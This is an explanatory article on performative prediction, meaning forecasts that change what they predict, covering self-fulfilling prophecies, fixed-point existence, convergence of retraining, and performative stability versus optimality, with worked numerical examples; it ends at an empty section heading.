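# Decision-making by agents whose predictions change their environment

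## What does it mean for a prediction to change the thing it predicts?

Forecasts of traffic, prices, elections and epidemics often change what they predict, because people hear them and act on them. Most theories of prediction assume that a forecast has no such effect, as is true of a forecast of rain. Suppose a concert ends and several thousand people open the same navigation app. An accident has half blocked the main road, and the app predicts from the current traffic that a small cross-country road will be faster. The prediction would have been right if the app had not announced it, but if enough drivers follow it, the small road fills up and is no longer faster.

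*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce performative prediction, a field of machine learning that studies such effects. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", performs an action instead of describing something. Reflexivity is an older and broader term for a two-way dependence in which a prediction about a system changes that system.

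Reflexivity matters most to agents that choose by predicting. In decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a driver, a central bank or a piece of software. Agents commonly choose by predicting what each option would lead to and taking the one with the best outcome. This method can fail if the predictions themselves affect what happens.

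### Three routes from a forecast to its target

Other people may hear the forecast and react, as the drivers do. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that a prediction can make itself either less or more accurate. Traffic forecasts tend to defeat themselves, whereas video recommendations tend to fulfil themselves because a platform prominently displays the videos it predicts a visitor will like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch them. These reactions raise the questions of whether a public forecast can be correct at all and whether a forecaster paid for accuracy has a reason to push events towards its forecasts.

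A forecast can also change its target even if no one else hears it, because the agent that made it acts on it. Some school districts in the United States predict each student's chance of graduating and spend extra resources on students whose chance looks low. An agent in that position is predicting a future that contains its own choices, so it needs to predict what it will do while still deciding what to do. It also may not see the whole situation, it may misjudge the consequences of its actions, and those actions may be too weak to bring about what it wants. Forecasts that are good on average may still be inadequate when rare disasters matter most.

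Retraining is the slowest way for predictions to change what they predict. A bank fits a model to its past loans and charges more interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The higher interest makes them more likely to default. Some applicants also change their payment patterns to look safer, which breaks the correlations the model relied on. When the bank retrains on the new records, it uses data that its earlier model helped shape. This raises the questions of whether repeated correction ever leads to a stable model, and whether an agent can find the faults in its model using data the model has influenced.

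These routes combine easily. In the bank's case, the bank acts, its customers react, and the records of both become data for the next model. For any of the routes, we can ask whether a forecast that comes true also leads to a good decision.

### From Merton's bank to the wheat growers

Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome it predicted. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible.

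The best-known term came twenty years later from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about a solvent bank in 1932 that is ruined when a false rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that prompts behaviour which makes it true. In a footnote he named its opposite, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prophecy fails. He also noted that the error is hard to correct because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along.

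The philosopher of science Karl Popper described the same difficulty as a problem of evidence. In *Science*, Popper (1957) called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", because the oracle's prophecy set off the events that ended with Oedipus killing his father. His concern there was psychoanalysis. If an analyst's expectations influence what patients say and dream, then the patients' responses are poor evidence for the analyst's theory. A bank has the same problem when it retrains its model on defaults it helped to cause.

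The financier George Soros, once a student of Popper's, built a general account of markets on the idea. In *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (2014), he writes that thinking has a cognitive function, to understand the world, and a manipulative function, to change it to one's advantage. People adjust their beliefs to fit the facts, and they also change the facts by acting on their beliefs. When both happen at once, neither the facts nor the beliefs are fixed. Whether "It is raining" is true doesn't depend on what the speaker thinks, but saying "I love you" may change how the listener behaves, and the listener's response may change whether the sentence remains true.

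None of these accounts gives a test for telling a self-fulfilling case from a self-defeating one. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, supplies one. Take a theory that yields predictions of some quantity, say the price of wheat, in two periods. The theory is self-defeating, relative to those predictions and a given group of agents, under four conditions:

1. The earlier prediction was true and the later one false.
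2. In the later period the agents believed the later prediction.
3. That belief explains why they changed their behaviour.
4. The change was enough to make the later prediction false.

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it would have been false but people's reaction to it makes it true. It is self-defeating if it would have been true but the reaction makes it false. In the standard example of a self-defeating prediction, an economist's theory forecasts wheat prices well until the economist publishes it. Growers then learn from it that a glut and a low price are coming, so they plant less wheat and the price rises.

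Harel compares two periods because nobody can observe what would have happened had a forecast stayed secret. But the fourth condition still requires that the growers' reaction, and not a drought, falsified the forecast, and we can't decide that without judging what would have happened otherwise. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes the counterfactual explicit by counting a belief as self-fulfilling only if a different belief would have produced a different outcome. Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand the causation. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so the convention does not count. The depositors in the parable do misunderstand the causation, because they take the bank's collapse as a sign that it was always unsound.

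A belief affects wheat, banks or roads only when someone who holds it acts differently to get something they want. The forecast need not be about human affairs. Merton thought it had to be, and offered Halley's comet as the contrast, since predicting its return does not alter its orbit. But the comet keeps its orbit because nobody has both a reason and the means to move it. Harel imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer believes the forecast, invents something that can, and the asteroid misses. The snow leopard, which many scientists once expected to go extinct soon, is a real example if conservation work is what stabilised its population.

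It is less clear whether the reacting party must hold beliefs. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum described a missile whose computer predicts a miss and sends new instructions, after which the missile corrects its course and hits. A critic replied that the missile obeys orders and holds no beliefs. Harel also requires belief, and so excludes a case in which a scientist forecasts the number of newspaper reports about scientific articles and is right only because newspapers report on the forecast. This requirement may be sensible in a theory of why science fails or succeeds, but a forecaster who wants to get the number right has to account for every causal path from the forecast to the outcome, whether or not it involves belief.

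### States, actions, models and losses

Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, lists the parts that any reflexive system needs: an environment, an agent with a goal, some way for the agent to perceive the environment and act on it, and an internal model that connects perceiving with acting. A thermostat has all of these, but Beinhocker does not count it as reflexive, because its rule never changes with experience and its environment, a room with one heater, is too simple. The list is still useful for simple systems that he would not call reflexive.

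Decision theory has standard names for these parts, shown here with the navigation app. The state is everything about the system at a given moment that affects what happens next, including a lorry that has just stalled in a tunnel. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as the speed of phones in moving cars. An action is something the agent does, such as recommending the small road to one driver. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each possible observation, such as "recommend the small road whenever it looks at least five minutes faster". A model is the agent's account of how states and actions lead to later states, for instance that every hundred extra cars add a minute.

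A loss measures how badly something went, so lower is better. If the app predicts 20 minutes and the drive takes 26, the squared-error loss is 6 × 6 = 36. A loss can also measure how bad a decision's results are, such as the total time that drivers spend in queues. A low loss of one kind does not guarantee a low loss of the other. Since outcomes are uncertain, agents usually compare expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. A road that takes 20 minutes 90% of the time and 60 minutes the other 10% has an expected duration of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes.

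### Observing a forecast and making one

A forecast's correlation with an outcome can differ from its effect on that outcome. Suppose a city has a football match one day in five, and a traffic service forecasts a jam on match days and a clear road on other days. Drivers avoid the road when they hear a jam forecast. On match days the chance of a jam is 70% with the jam forecast, and would be 95% if the service forecast a clear road. On other days the chance is 20% with the clear-road forecast, and would be 5% if the service forecast a jam.

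An observer of the service will find that jams are more common on days with a jam forecast. But if someone makes the service issue the same forecast every day, whatever is on at the stadium, jams will be less common with a jam forecast than with a clear one. With a jam forecast every day, the chance of a jam is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 18%. With a clear forecast every day, it is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20% = 35%.

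| Forecast | Chance of a jam when an observer sees this forecast | Chance of a jam when someone imposes this forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jam | 70% | 18% |
| Clear road | 20% | 35% |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(Y \| X = x) is the probability of Y given that one observes X = x. P(Y \| do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone intervenes to set X to x. The columns differ here because the match influences both the forecast and the traffic, and an intervention removes the match's influence on the forecast.

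Experiments on expectations remove links of this kind. In a design Biggs describes, researchers choose students at random, convince their teacher that these students have especially high potential, and compare them with their classmates at the end of the year. If researchers only observed that favoured students do well, they could not separate the effect of the teacher's expectation from the teacher's ability to recognise talent. Outside experiments, this separation is hard. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) discusses prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. It notes that donors and journalists respond to polls, debates, party data and market prices all at once, so the record alone rarely isolates the effect of the prices. The paper also uses "self-fulfilling" in a modest sense that fits this notation, meaning that a public forecast raises the probability of the outcome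 without guaranteeing it.

The reaction function can now have an exact definition. It is the rule that gives, for each forecast an agent might make, the distribution of outcomes that follows from making it:

P(outcome \| do(forecast)).

Ordinary prediction is the special case in which the outcome's distribution is the same for every forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast F of a quantity Y correct when it equals the distribution it brings about, F = P(Y \| do(F)). Such a forecast is a self-consistent prediction. If announcing that a drive will take f minutes always makes it take 40 − f minutes, then announcing 10 yields 30, announcing 30 yields 10, and only an announcement of 20 comes true. For some other relationships between forecast and outcome, no self-consistent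 prediction exists.

Reactions to a prediction can be written as a function even when the predictor doesn't know that function. Harel classifies self-defeating reactions partly by whether they can be predicted. Growers who plant less when they expect a low price react predictably. The engineer's invention was unpredictable, since anyone who could foresee it in detail would already have invented it. Harel also considers growers who deliberately produce too little, at some cost to themselves, to discredit a government economist whose forecasts keep the controlled price down. These growers choose their reaction after seeing the forecast, in order to make it false.

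### Accurate forecasts and good decisions

A forecast's correctness need not align with the desirability of the outcome, as Boeken and colleagues point out. The rumour about Merton's bank came true because depositors acted on it, and they lost a sound bank as a result. If a school district predicts that a student will drop out, steps in, and sees the student graduate, its forecast was wrong but it got the result it wanted. Patomäki (2019) goes further in *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, arguing that the main aim of the social sciences is to bring about desirable outcomes, not to predict accurately.

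We can judge a forecast's accuracy by comparing it with what happened. To judge whether making that forecast was a good decision, we also need to know what would have happened if the agent had made a different one. A long run of accurate forecasts may contain no information about that.

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it assigns a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can be calibrated on the outcomes it causes and still have the highest expected loss possible. In a simple case, the reaction function makes any probability p the forecaster announces the true probability, so every announcement is correct. The expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and zero when p is 0 or 1. If the event is a bank failure,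 a forecaster judged only on its errors has no reason to prefer announcing 0, which keeps the bank open, to announcing 1, which closes it.

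## Can such a prediction be correct, and will repeated correction find it?

A pollster's private figures show that a candidate will win 58% of the vote, but publishing a high figure makes some supporters relax and stay at home. Suppose each published point above 50% lowers the candidate's result by 0.6 points. If the pollster publishes 58%, the candidate gets about 53%. If the pollster allows for this and publishes 53%, more supporters turn out and the candidate gets about 56%. Every correction provokes a new reaction, which led Morgenstern and others to doubt that anyone could predict social events correctly in public. But a published forecast of 55% comes true, because 58 − 0.6 × 5 = 55.

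### Why a continuous reaction has a fixed point

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, proved that a forecast that remains correct after people react to it exists if the outcome stays within a fixed range and the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Grunberg and Modigliani worked with prices, and Simon worked with elections, in which voters may switch to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the predicted loser (an underdog effect).

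The proof is short for a single quantity between 0 and 1. Let R(F) be the outcome that follows the forecast F. Since the outcome also lies between 0 and 1, the gap R(F) − F is zero or positive when F is 0, and zero or negative when F is 1. Because R is continuous, the gap must be zero for at least one forecast in that range, and that forecast comes true. For several quantities at once, such as the prices of several crops, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map of a closed, bounded and convex region into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

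A forecaster who knows the reaction function can solve F = R(F) in private and publish the answer at the first attempt, so this argument does not involve correcting a forecast step by step. The philosopher Roger Buck thought it did, and that a correct public forecast was possible provided the series of corrected forecasts converged. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake.

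### What the forecaster has to know

Knowing the reaction function is demanding because, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, it includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If only half of the candidate's supporters believe the pollster, each published point above 50% lowers the candidate's result by 0.3 points instead of 0.6, and the correct forecast moves from 55% to about 56.2%. A correct forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it. Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension to farm prices, where growers' expectations in one season affect the price in the next. With a perfect public forecast, the price swings shrank until the price settled, but with an imperfect one the price never reached equilibrium.

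Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes the requirement by letting people learn from their errors. In it, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If hermits make up a significant share of the group, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not.

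Continuity is also open to challenge. The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices, and *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* is another attempt to refute Simon's use of it. The objection matters little for a large electorate. A million voters can produce only a million and one vote shares, but if the count is a continuous reaction rounded to the nearest vote, the forecast at the fixed point misses by less than one vote. A forecast can also concern the probability of a choice, which can vary continuously even when the choice itself is discrete.

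Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied public predictions in a model of a whole economy trading under uncertainty. Even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct prediction could fail to exist unless the forecaster based it on a very narrow class of data. Continuity thus needs to be checked in each case, and it is least plausible where one decision-maker responds to a threshold.

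### An epidemic forecast that is always wrong

In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster announces the probability F that an epidemic will cause many infections. Officials impose social distancing if F is above 1/2, and otherwise do nothing. Distancing always keeps infections low, and without it there are always many.

Officials act only if the forecaster announces a probability of many infections above 50%. If the forecaster announces 80%, they act, and the true probability is 0%. If the forecaster announces 30%, they do nothing, and the true probability is 100%. They also do nothing at exactly 50%, so that forecast is wrong too. Every possible announcement is off by at least 50 percentage points.

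The fixed point is missing because the reaction jumps down from 1 to 0 as the forecast passes 1/2. With a single quantity, a reaction that jumps only upwards still has a fixed point, so a correct forecast can fail to exist only if a slightly higher forecast makes the outcome much lower at some point. A correct forecast would exist if the officials responded gradually. For example, if they imposed distancing with probability F, the chance of many infections would be 1 − F, and a forecast of 50% would be correct.

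### Forecasting what follows from each response

The forecaster can also keep the officials' rule and instead make a conditional forecast, which gives one prediction for each possible response. Here it would put the chance of many infections at 100% without distancing and at 0% with it. Officials who want few infections then impose distancing, infections stay low, and the forecast is correct. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

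The officials' choice still depends on the forecast, but the outcome of each choice does not. Boeken and colleagues call an outcome Y forecast-invariant, given a response A, if P(Y \| A, do(F)) = P(Y \| A). Once we know the response, the forecast F makes no further difference to the probability of the outcome.

Their first theorem identifies when this approach is sure to work, given only a diagram of which things influence which and no information about the strength or form of the influences. Every system with that diagram has a correct conditional forecast exactly when the response blocks every path in the diagram that could connect the forecast with the outcome. If a path remains open, at least one system with the same diagram has no correct forecast, though particular systems may still have one, for instance because their reactions are continuous. The 1954 argument relies on this continuity,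 whereas the theorem relies on the paths in the diagram.

Even after the forecaster conditions on the distancing measure, the forecast and the outcome can be linked in two ways. First, some people may hear the forecast and stay at home without waiting for officials, so the forecaster has to condition on their behaviour as well. Second, officials may act partly on private hospital reports that also indicate how fast the disease is spreading. If they impose distancing despite a mild forecast, the reports were probably bad, so many infections are more likely than if they had imposed it after an alarming forecast. In this second case, conditioning on the measure creates the link.

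Forecasters can check only part of a conditional forecast against data. In the epidemic example, a forecaster could put the chance of many infections without distancing at 30% when it is 100%. Officials would still choose distancing, because the forecast chance with distancing is 0%, and nobody would observe the error. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct, since it is right about every response that can actually occur, but not counterfactually correct. They also mention a simpler remedy that some forecasters used for Covid-19, predicting only over periods too short for new health measures to take effect.

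### Correcting a forecast again and again

A forecaster who doesn't know the reaction function might try to find the fixed point by trial and error. The simplest method is to announce a forecast, observe the outcome, and announce that outcome as the next forecast. Whether this works depends on how strongly the outcome reacts to the forecast.

Suppose the outcome is y = a + bF, so that b is the change in the outcome for each unit of change in the forecast. Setting y = F gives the fixed point F\* = a/(1 − b), as long as b is not 1. Subtracting F\* from both sides of the rule gives

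y − F\* = b(F − F\*).

Each correction therefore multiplies the distance from the correct forecast by b. The distance shrinks if b lies between −1 and 1. If b is negative, the forecasts alternate between too high and too low. In each of the three systems below, the correct forecast is 0.4 and the forecaster starts at 0.5.

| a | b | First forecast | After 1 correction | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
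|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.413 | 0.406 |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.388 | 0.406 |
| 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 0.906 |

In the third system, each correction overshoots by more than the last. If the quantity is a share, which must lie between 0 and 1, the forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 1 forever. A forecaster who announced 0.4 on the first day would have been right from then on.

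Smaller corrections solve the problem in this case. If the forecaster moves only halfway from the old forecast to the observed outcome, the forecasts for the third system go from 0.5 to 0.375 to 0.406 and approach 0.4. The forecaster can also search by repeatedly halving the range that contains a correct forecast. Announcing 0.5 yields an outcome of 0.25, which is below the forecast, so a correct forecast lies between 0 and 0.5. Announcing 0.25 yields 0.625, which is above the forecast, so one lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Ten announcements narrow the range to less than a thousandth. Halving works for any single quantity that reacts continuously to the forecast, although most of the announcements are wrong.

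Smaller steps do not help when people follow the forecast too eagerly. Suppose F is the share of depositors that a newspaper expects to withdraw their money, with a = −0.2 and b = 1.5. The fixed point is again 0.4, but a forecast of 0.5 leads to withdrawals of 0.55, and a forecast of 0.55 leads to 0.625. Any step towards the observed outcome therefore moves the forecast further from 0.4. Since withdrawals can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, this system has two other correct forecasts, that nobody will withdraw and that everybody will. Repeated correction leads to the first if it starts below 0.4 and to the second if it starts above.

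### From one forecast to a retrained model

The same question arises when a forecaster retrains a whole model, as the bank does with its loan records, instead of correcting a single number. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that predicts travel time from the weather. Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes on a dry day and rain adds 10. For every minute the forecast exceeds 20, enough drivers avoid the route to shorten the trip by half a minute.

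A model fitted before anyone used it predicts that a trip in the rain will take 30 minutes. Once drivers see this forecast, the trip takes 25. The retrained model predicts 25, and the trip takes 27.5. After the next retraining, the trip takes 26.25. The predictions eventually settle at 26⅔ minutes, where retraining no longer changes them.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss of all the available models on the data that its own use produces, so that retraining changes nothing. This is a weaker requirement than self-consistency. Suppose it rains on half the days and the model must predict the same travel time in all weather. The stable prediction is 23⅓ minutes, even though every dry trip takes 5 minutes less and every rainy one 5 minutes more, because no other single number would fit those trips better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that stability is easy to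 check by collecting data while the model is in use, fitting a new model, and seeing whether it does any better on those data. A performatively optimal model, which has the lowest loss after counting the change it causes, is harder to identify because the current data generally contain no information about how other models would do in use.

The founding paper of the field, *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), gives a condition under which retraining reaches a stable model. It uses three quantities:

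- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The distance is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model's parameters change. A smaller β means a smoother loss.
- Curvature, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards around its lowest point.

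Suppose two versions of a model differ by a distance d. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the expected loss differ by at most βεd. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a change in slope moves its minimum, so the two retrained models differ by at most εβd/γ. If ε < γ/β, each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. So there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. For the linear rule and squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the size of b, so the condition becomes the familiar −1 < b < 1.

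Perdomo and colleagues also show that the guarantee fails if one drops any part of the condition. Without curvature, it can fail however weak the reactions are. Suppose the loss is yθ, where the parameter θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the outcome y is the θ in use multiplied by a tiny positive number. The stable value is θ = 0. But if θ is slightly positive, y is too, so retraining moves θ to −1, where the loss is lowest. This makes y negative, and the next round of retraining moves θ to 1. Retraining keeps jumping between the extremes because the loss has no curvature to keep the best choice near its previous value.

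A stable model can exist even where retraining fails to find it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one exists if the loss is convex and continuous, the parameters stay within a closed and bounded range, and the sensitivity is finite, however large. The theorem is close to a machine-learning version of the 1954 result, but it does not cover reactions like the epidemic threshold, because a jump has no finite sensitivity. They use almost the same threshold as an example of a system with no stable model, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

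Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that adjusting the model slightly after each round, instead of refitting it completely, converges under the same condition, ε < γ/β. At or above the threshold, it can fail for any choice of step sizes. This is compatible with the success of smaller steps in the third linear system, because the sensitivity ε measures only the size of a reaction, not its direction. A guarantee that uses only ε therefore has to cover both b = −1.5, where smaller steps help, and b = 1.5, where they don't.

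Real forecasters also work with limited samples. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, below the threshold, the learner converges even if it updates and redeploys the model after every observation. When reactions were weak, this worked better in their experiments than waiting for more data, but it worked worse when reactions were strong.

### Several learners in one environment

Banks, trading firms and navigation apps usually share their environment with other learners. When one bank retrains its model, it changes how borrowers behave, which changes other banks' data. Those banks' new models may then affect the first bank. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, represent these influences in a table they call the reflexivity matrix. The entry in row i and column j is an upper limit on how far learner i's best model can move when learner j's model changes by one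 unit. It equals the sensitivity of learner i's loss slope to learner j's model, divided by the curvature of learner i's loss.

Whether retraining converges depends on how the entries combine. Suppose a 1-unit change in bank B's model moves bank A's best model by 4 units, and a 1-unit change in A's model moves B's best model by 0.2. A disturbance that starts at B grows when it reaches A, but it returns to B multiplied by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so it dies out. Now suppose each bank's best model moves by 0.6 for each unit of change in its own model and by another 0.6 for each unit in the other's. Every entry is below 1, but if both models shift by 1 unit, both best models shift by 1.2, so the disturbance grows.

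The outcome in such cases depends on the spectral radius of the matrix, the factor per round by which repeated multiplication by the matrix enlarges or shrinks a vector in the long run. It is about 0.89 for the first pair of banks (the square root of 0.8, since the round trip takes two rounds) and 1.2 for the second. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the spectral radius is below 1, exactly one set of models is stable for all learners together. Simultaneous retraining then approaches that set from any start, and the total excess loss stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. The proof assumes that every learner's loss has positive curvature and that each learner finds its exact best response in every round. With one learner, the condition reduces to that of Perdomo and colleagues.

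A criterion that tracks which learners affect which can guarantee convergence under much stronger influences. In a ring of 100 learners where each affects only the next, with strength c, an earlier criterion that combined all the influences into one number guaranteed convergence only for c below 0.1. The criterion based on the spectral radius guarantees it for any c below 1.

For spectral radii above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove a narrower result. They construct a family of systems with spectral radius 1 + δ and a hidden quantity that is either positive or negative. The stable points in the two cases are far apart, on opposite sides of zero. The learners' data is so noisy that nobody can reliably tell the two cases apart for about 1/(2δ) rounds, which is 50 rounds if δ is 0.01. A learner on the wrong side loses at least a fixed amount per round. The expected total loss therefore grows in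 proportion to the number of rounds over that period, whatever learning method the learners use and even if they pool their data. The result does not extend to every system above the threshold, and Mahrous and Di Pietro leave open which of those systems learners can still master.

Much of the difficulty in this construction comes from the noise. If we replace 1 + δ with 1 − δ and keep the same noise, the two stable points are just as far apart, the data are just as uninformative, and being on the wrong side is just as harmful. Learning from noisy data is therefore slow just below the threshold of 1 as well as just above it. The threshold is sharp only for exact retraining, which under the stated assumptions always converges below 1 and can diverge above it.

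The spectral radius of a real market would be hard to measure. Each matrix entry depends on how one learner's best model would change if another learner used a different model, and a shock that affects both learners at once can be mistaken for one influencing the other. Learners can lower the entries by adding a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, which increases curvature. This may bring the spectral radius below 1, but it generally also moves the stable point.

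### How hard it is to find a stable model

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that no method, retraining or otherwise, is likely to be fast in every case above the threshold. Finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete even when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. A fast method for finding stable models would also give a fast method for finding Nash equilibria, which researchers think is unlikely to exist.

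The proof hides a hard problem inside a mild reaction. Take any continuous function T whose fixed points are difficult to find. Now imagine data that mostly echo the current model x, with a small admixture of T:

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x), where λ is a small positive number.

A small λ keeps the strength of the reaction close to 1, but g and T have the same fixed points, so finding an exact fixed point of g also finds one of T. Approximate solutions have to be more accurate as λ shrinks. The problem remains hard even with squared error and a linear reaction, if each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1. For a model that is stable to within 0.001, on the measure that Anagnostides and colleagues use, hard cases occur with εβ/γ no higher than about 1.07. In a narrow zone even closer to 1, fast methods still work, although simple retraining may not.

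A second result does not depend on any unproved belief about PPAD. If a learner can find out about the reaction only by deploying a model and seeing which model would fit the resulting data best, then in the worst case the number of deployments any method needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Halving the range takes ten announcements for one quantity, but it has no comparably quick counterpart for a model with hundreds of parameters. These results concern the worst case, and many real reactions may be far easier.

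The difficulty changes if the forecaster may choose at random between several forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* starts from algorithms that keep a forecaster's average errors small even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The forecaster runs such an algorithm for n rounds on real reactions, keeps the n forecasting rules it produces, and draws one at random for each new case. The average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller. The method doesn't require reactions to change continuously with the forecast, but it covers only reactions in which a prediction changes the outcome and not the information the prediction was based on. It also guarantees accuracy only on average, according to a set of tests the forecaster picks in advance.

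In the epidemic example, the choice among those tests determines whether the forecaster looks well calibrated. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between announcing a 50% and a 51% chance of many infections. At 50% officials do nothing and there are many infections, and at 51% they act and there are few. Many infections therefore follow about half of the announcements, so the forecaster looks well calibrated to anyone who rounds the forecasts to the nearest ten percent. Anyone who checks the two figures separately will see that many infections always follow 50% and never follow 51%.

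## Does a prediction that comes true lead to a good decision?

A forecast can come true and still do harm, as when predicting a bank run causes one. If a warning of many infections leads officials to prevent them, the forecast has done good even though it turned out wrong. A forecaster could not keep issuing false warnings for this purpose for long, since officials would stop believing them.

Whether a forecast F is self-consistent depends only on F and the outcome R(F) that it brings about. To judge whether making F was a good decision, we must compare R(F) with R(G) for every other forecast G the agent could have made, which requires a measure of how good each outcome is.

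### A loss that includes the reaction

Performative optimality makes this comparison, using the loss as its measure. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data when a model with parameter θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on those data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of the available models. The parameter θ appears twice in the formula because the model affects both the data and the loss on any given data. Retraining treats the data as fixed, so it does not account for the model's effect on them.

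Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which we can recast as an exam. Half of the students have a strong record (x = 1) and half have a weak one (x = −1). A model predicts that a student will pass with probability 1/2 + θx. Teachers see the prediction and give more attention to students they expect to pass, so the true probability is

1/2 + μx + εθx,

where μ is the effect of the student's record and ε is the strength of the reaction. For a strong student, let p = 1/2 + θ be the prediction and q = 1/2 + μ + εθ the true probability. The expected squared error is then

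q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the error due to chance, and (p − q)² is the error due to a wrong probability. The case of weak students is symmetric and has the same expected loss.

Retraining sets p to the pass rate in the latest records. It stops changing the model when p = q, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). To find the optimal model, we put both formulas into the loss and get 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². If ε is below 1/2, this is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the results are:

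| Model | θ | Prediction for strong students | Their true chance | Loss due to chance | Loss due to wrong probability | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before anyone used it | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.188 | 0.003 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 77% | 77% | 0.179 | 0 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.170 |

The optimal model predicts a 90% chance for strong students, but this prediction produces a chance of only 80%. The exaggeration adds 0.010 to the loss, but it also makes exam results easier to predict, which lowers the loss by 0.019. If reactions work against the predictions, so that ε is negative, the optimal model understates instead. With ε = −0.25, it predicts 63% for strong students when their true chance is 67%.

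The overall pass rate is 50% under all three models, so the lower loss does not mean that more students pass. Compared with the stable model, the optimal model raises the strong students' pass rate from 77% to 80% and lowers the weak students' rate from 23% to 20%.

A school that wants more passes could set the loss to −y, where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* mentions losses of this kind, which favour a desired outcome instead of accuracy. Performative risk then measures what the school cares about, but every model is stable, because the average of −y on any fixed set of records is the same whatever the model predicts. Retraining on those records therefore cannot lower the average loss.

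Even when the loss measures accuracy, retraining would replace the optimal model with a worse one. With θ = 0.4, 80% of strong students in the records pass, so retraining lowers θ to 0.3, and the next round lowers it to 0.275. Each new model fits the latest records better than the model it replaces, but once the new models are in use, the loss rises from 0.170 to 0.175 and then to 0.178.

### Retraining towards the worst model

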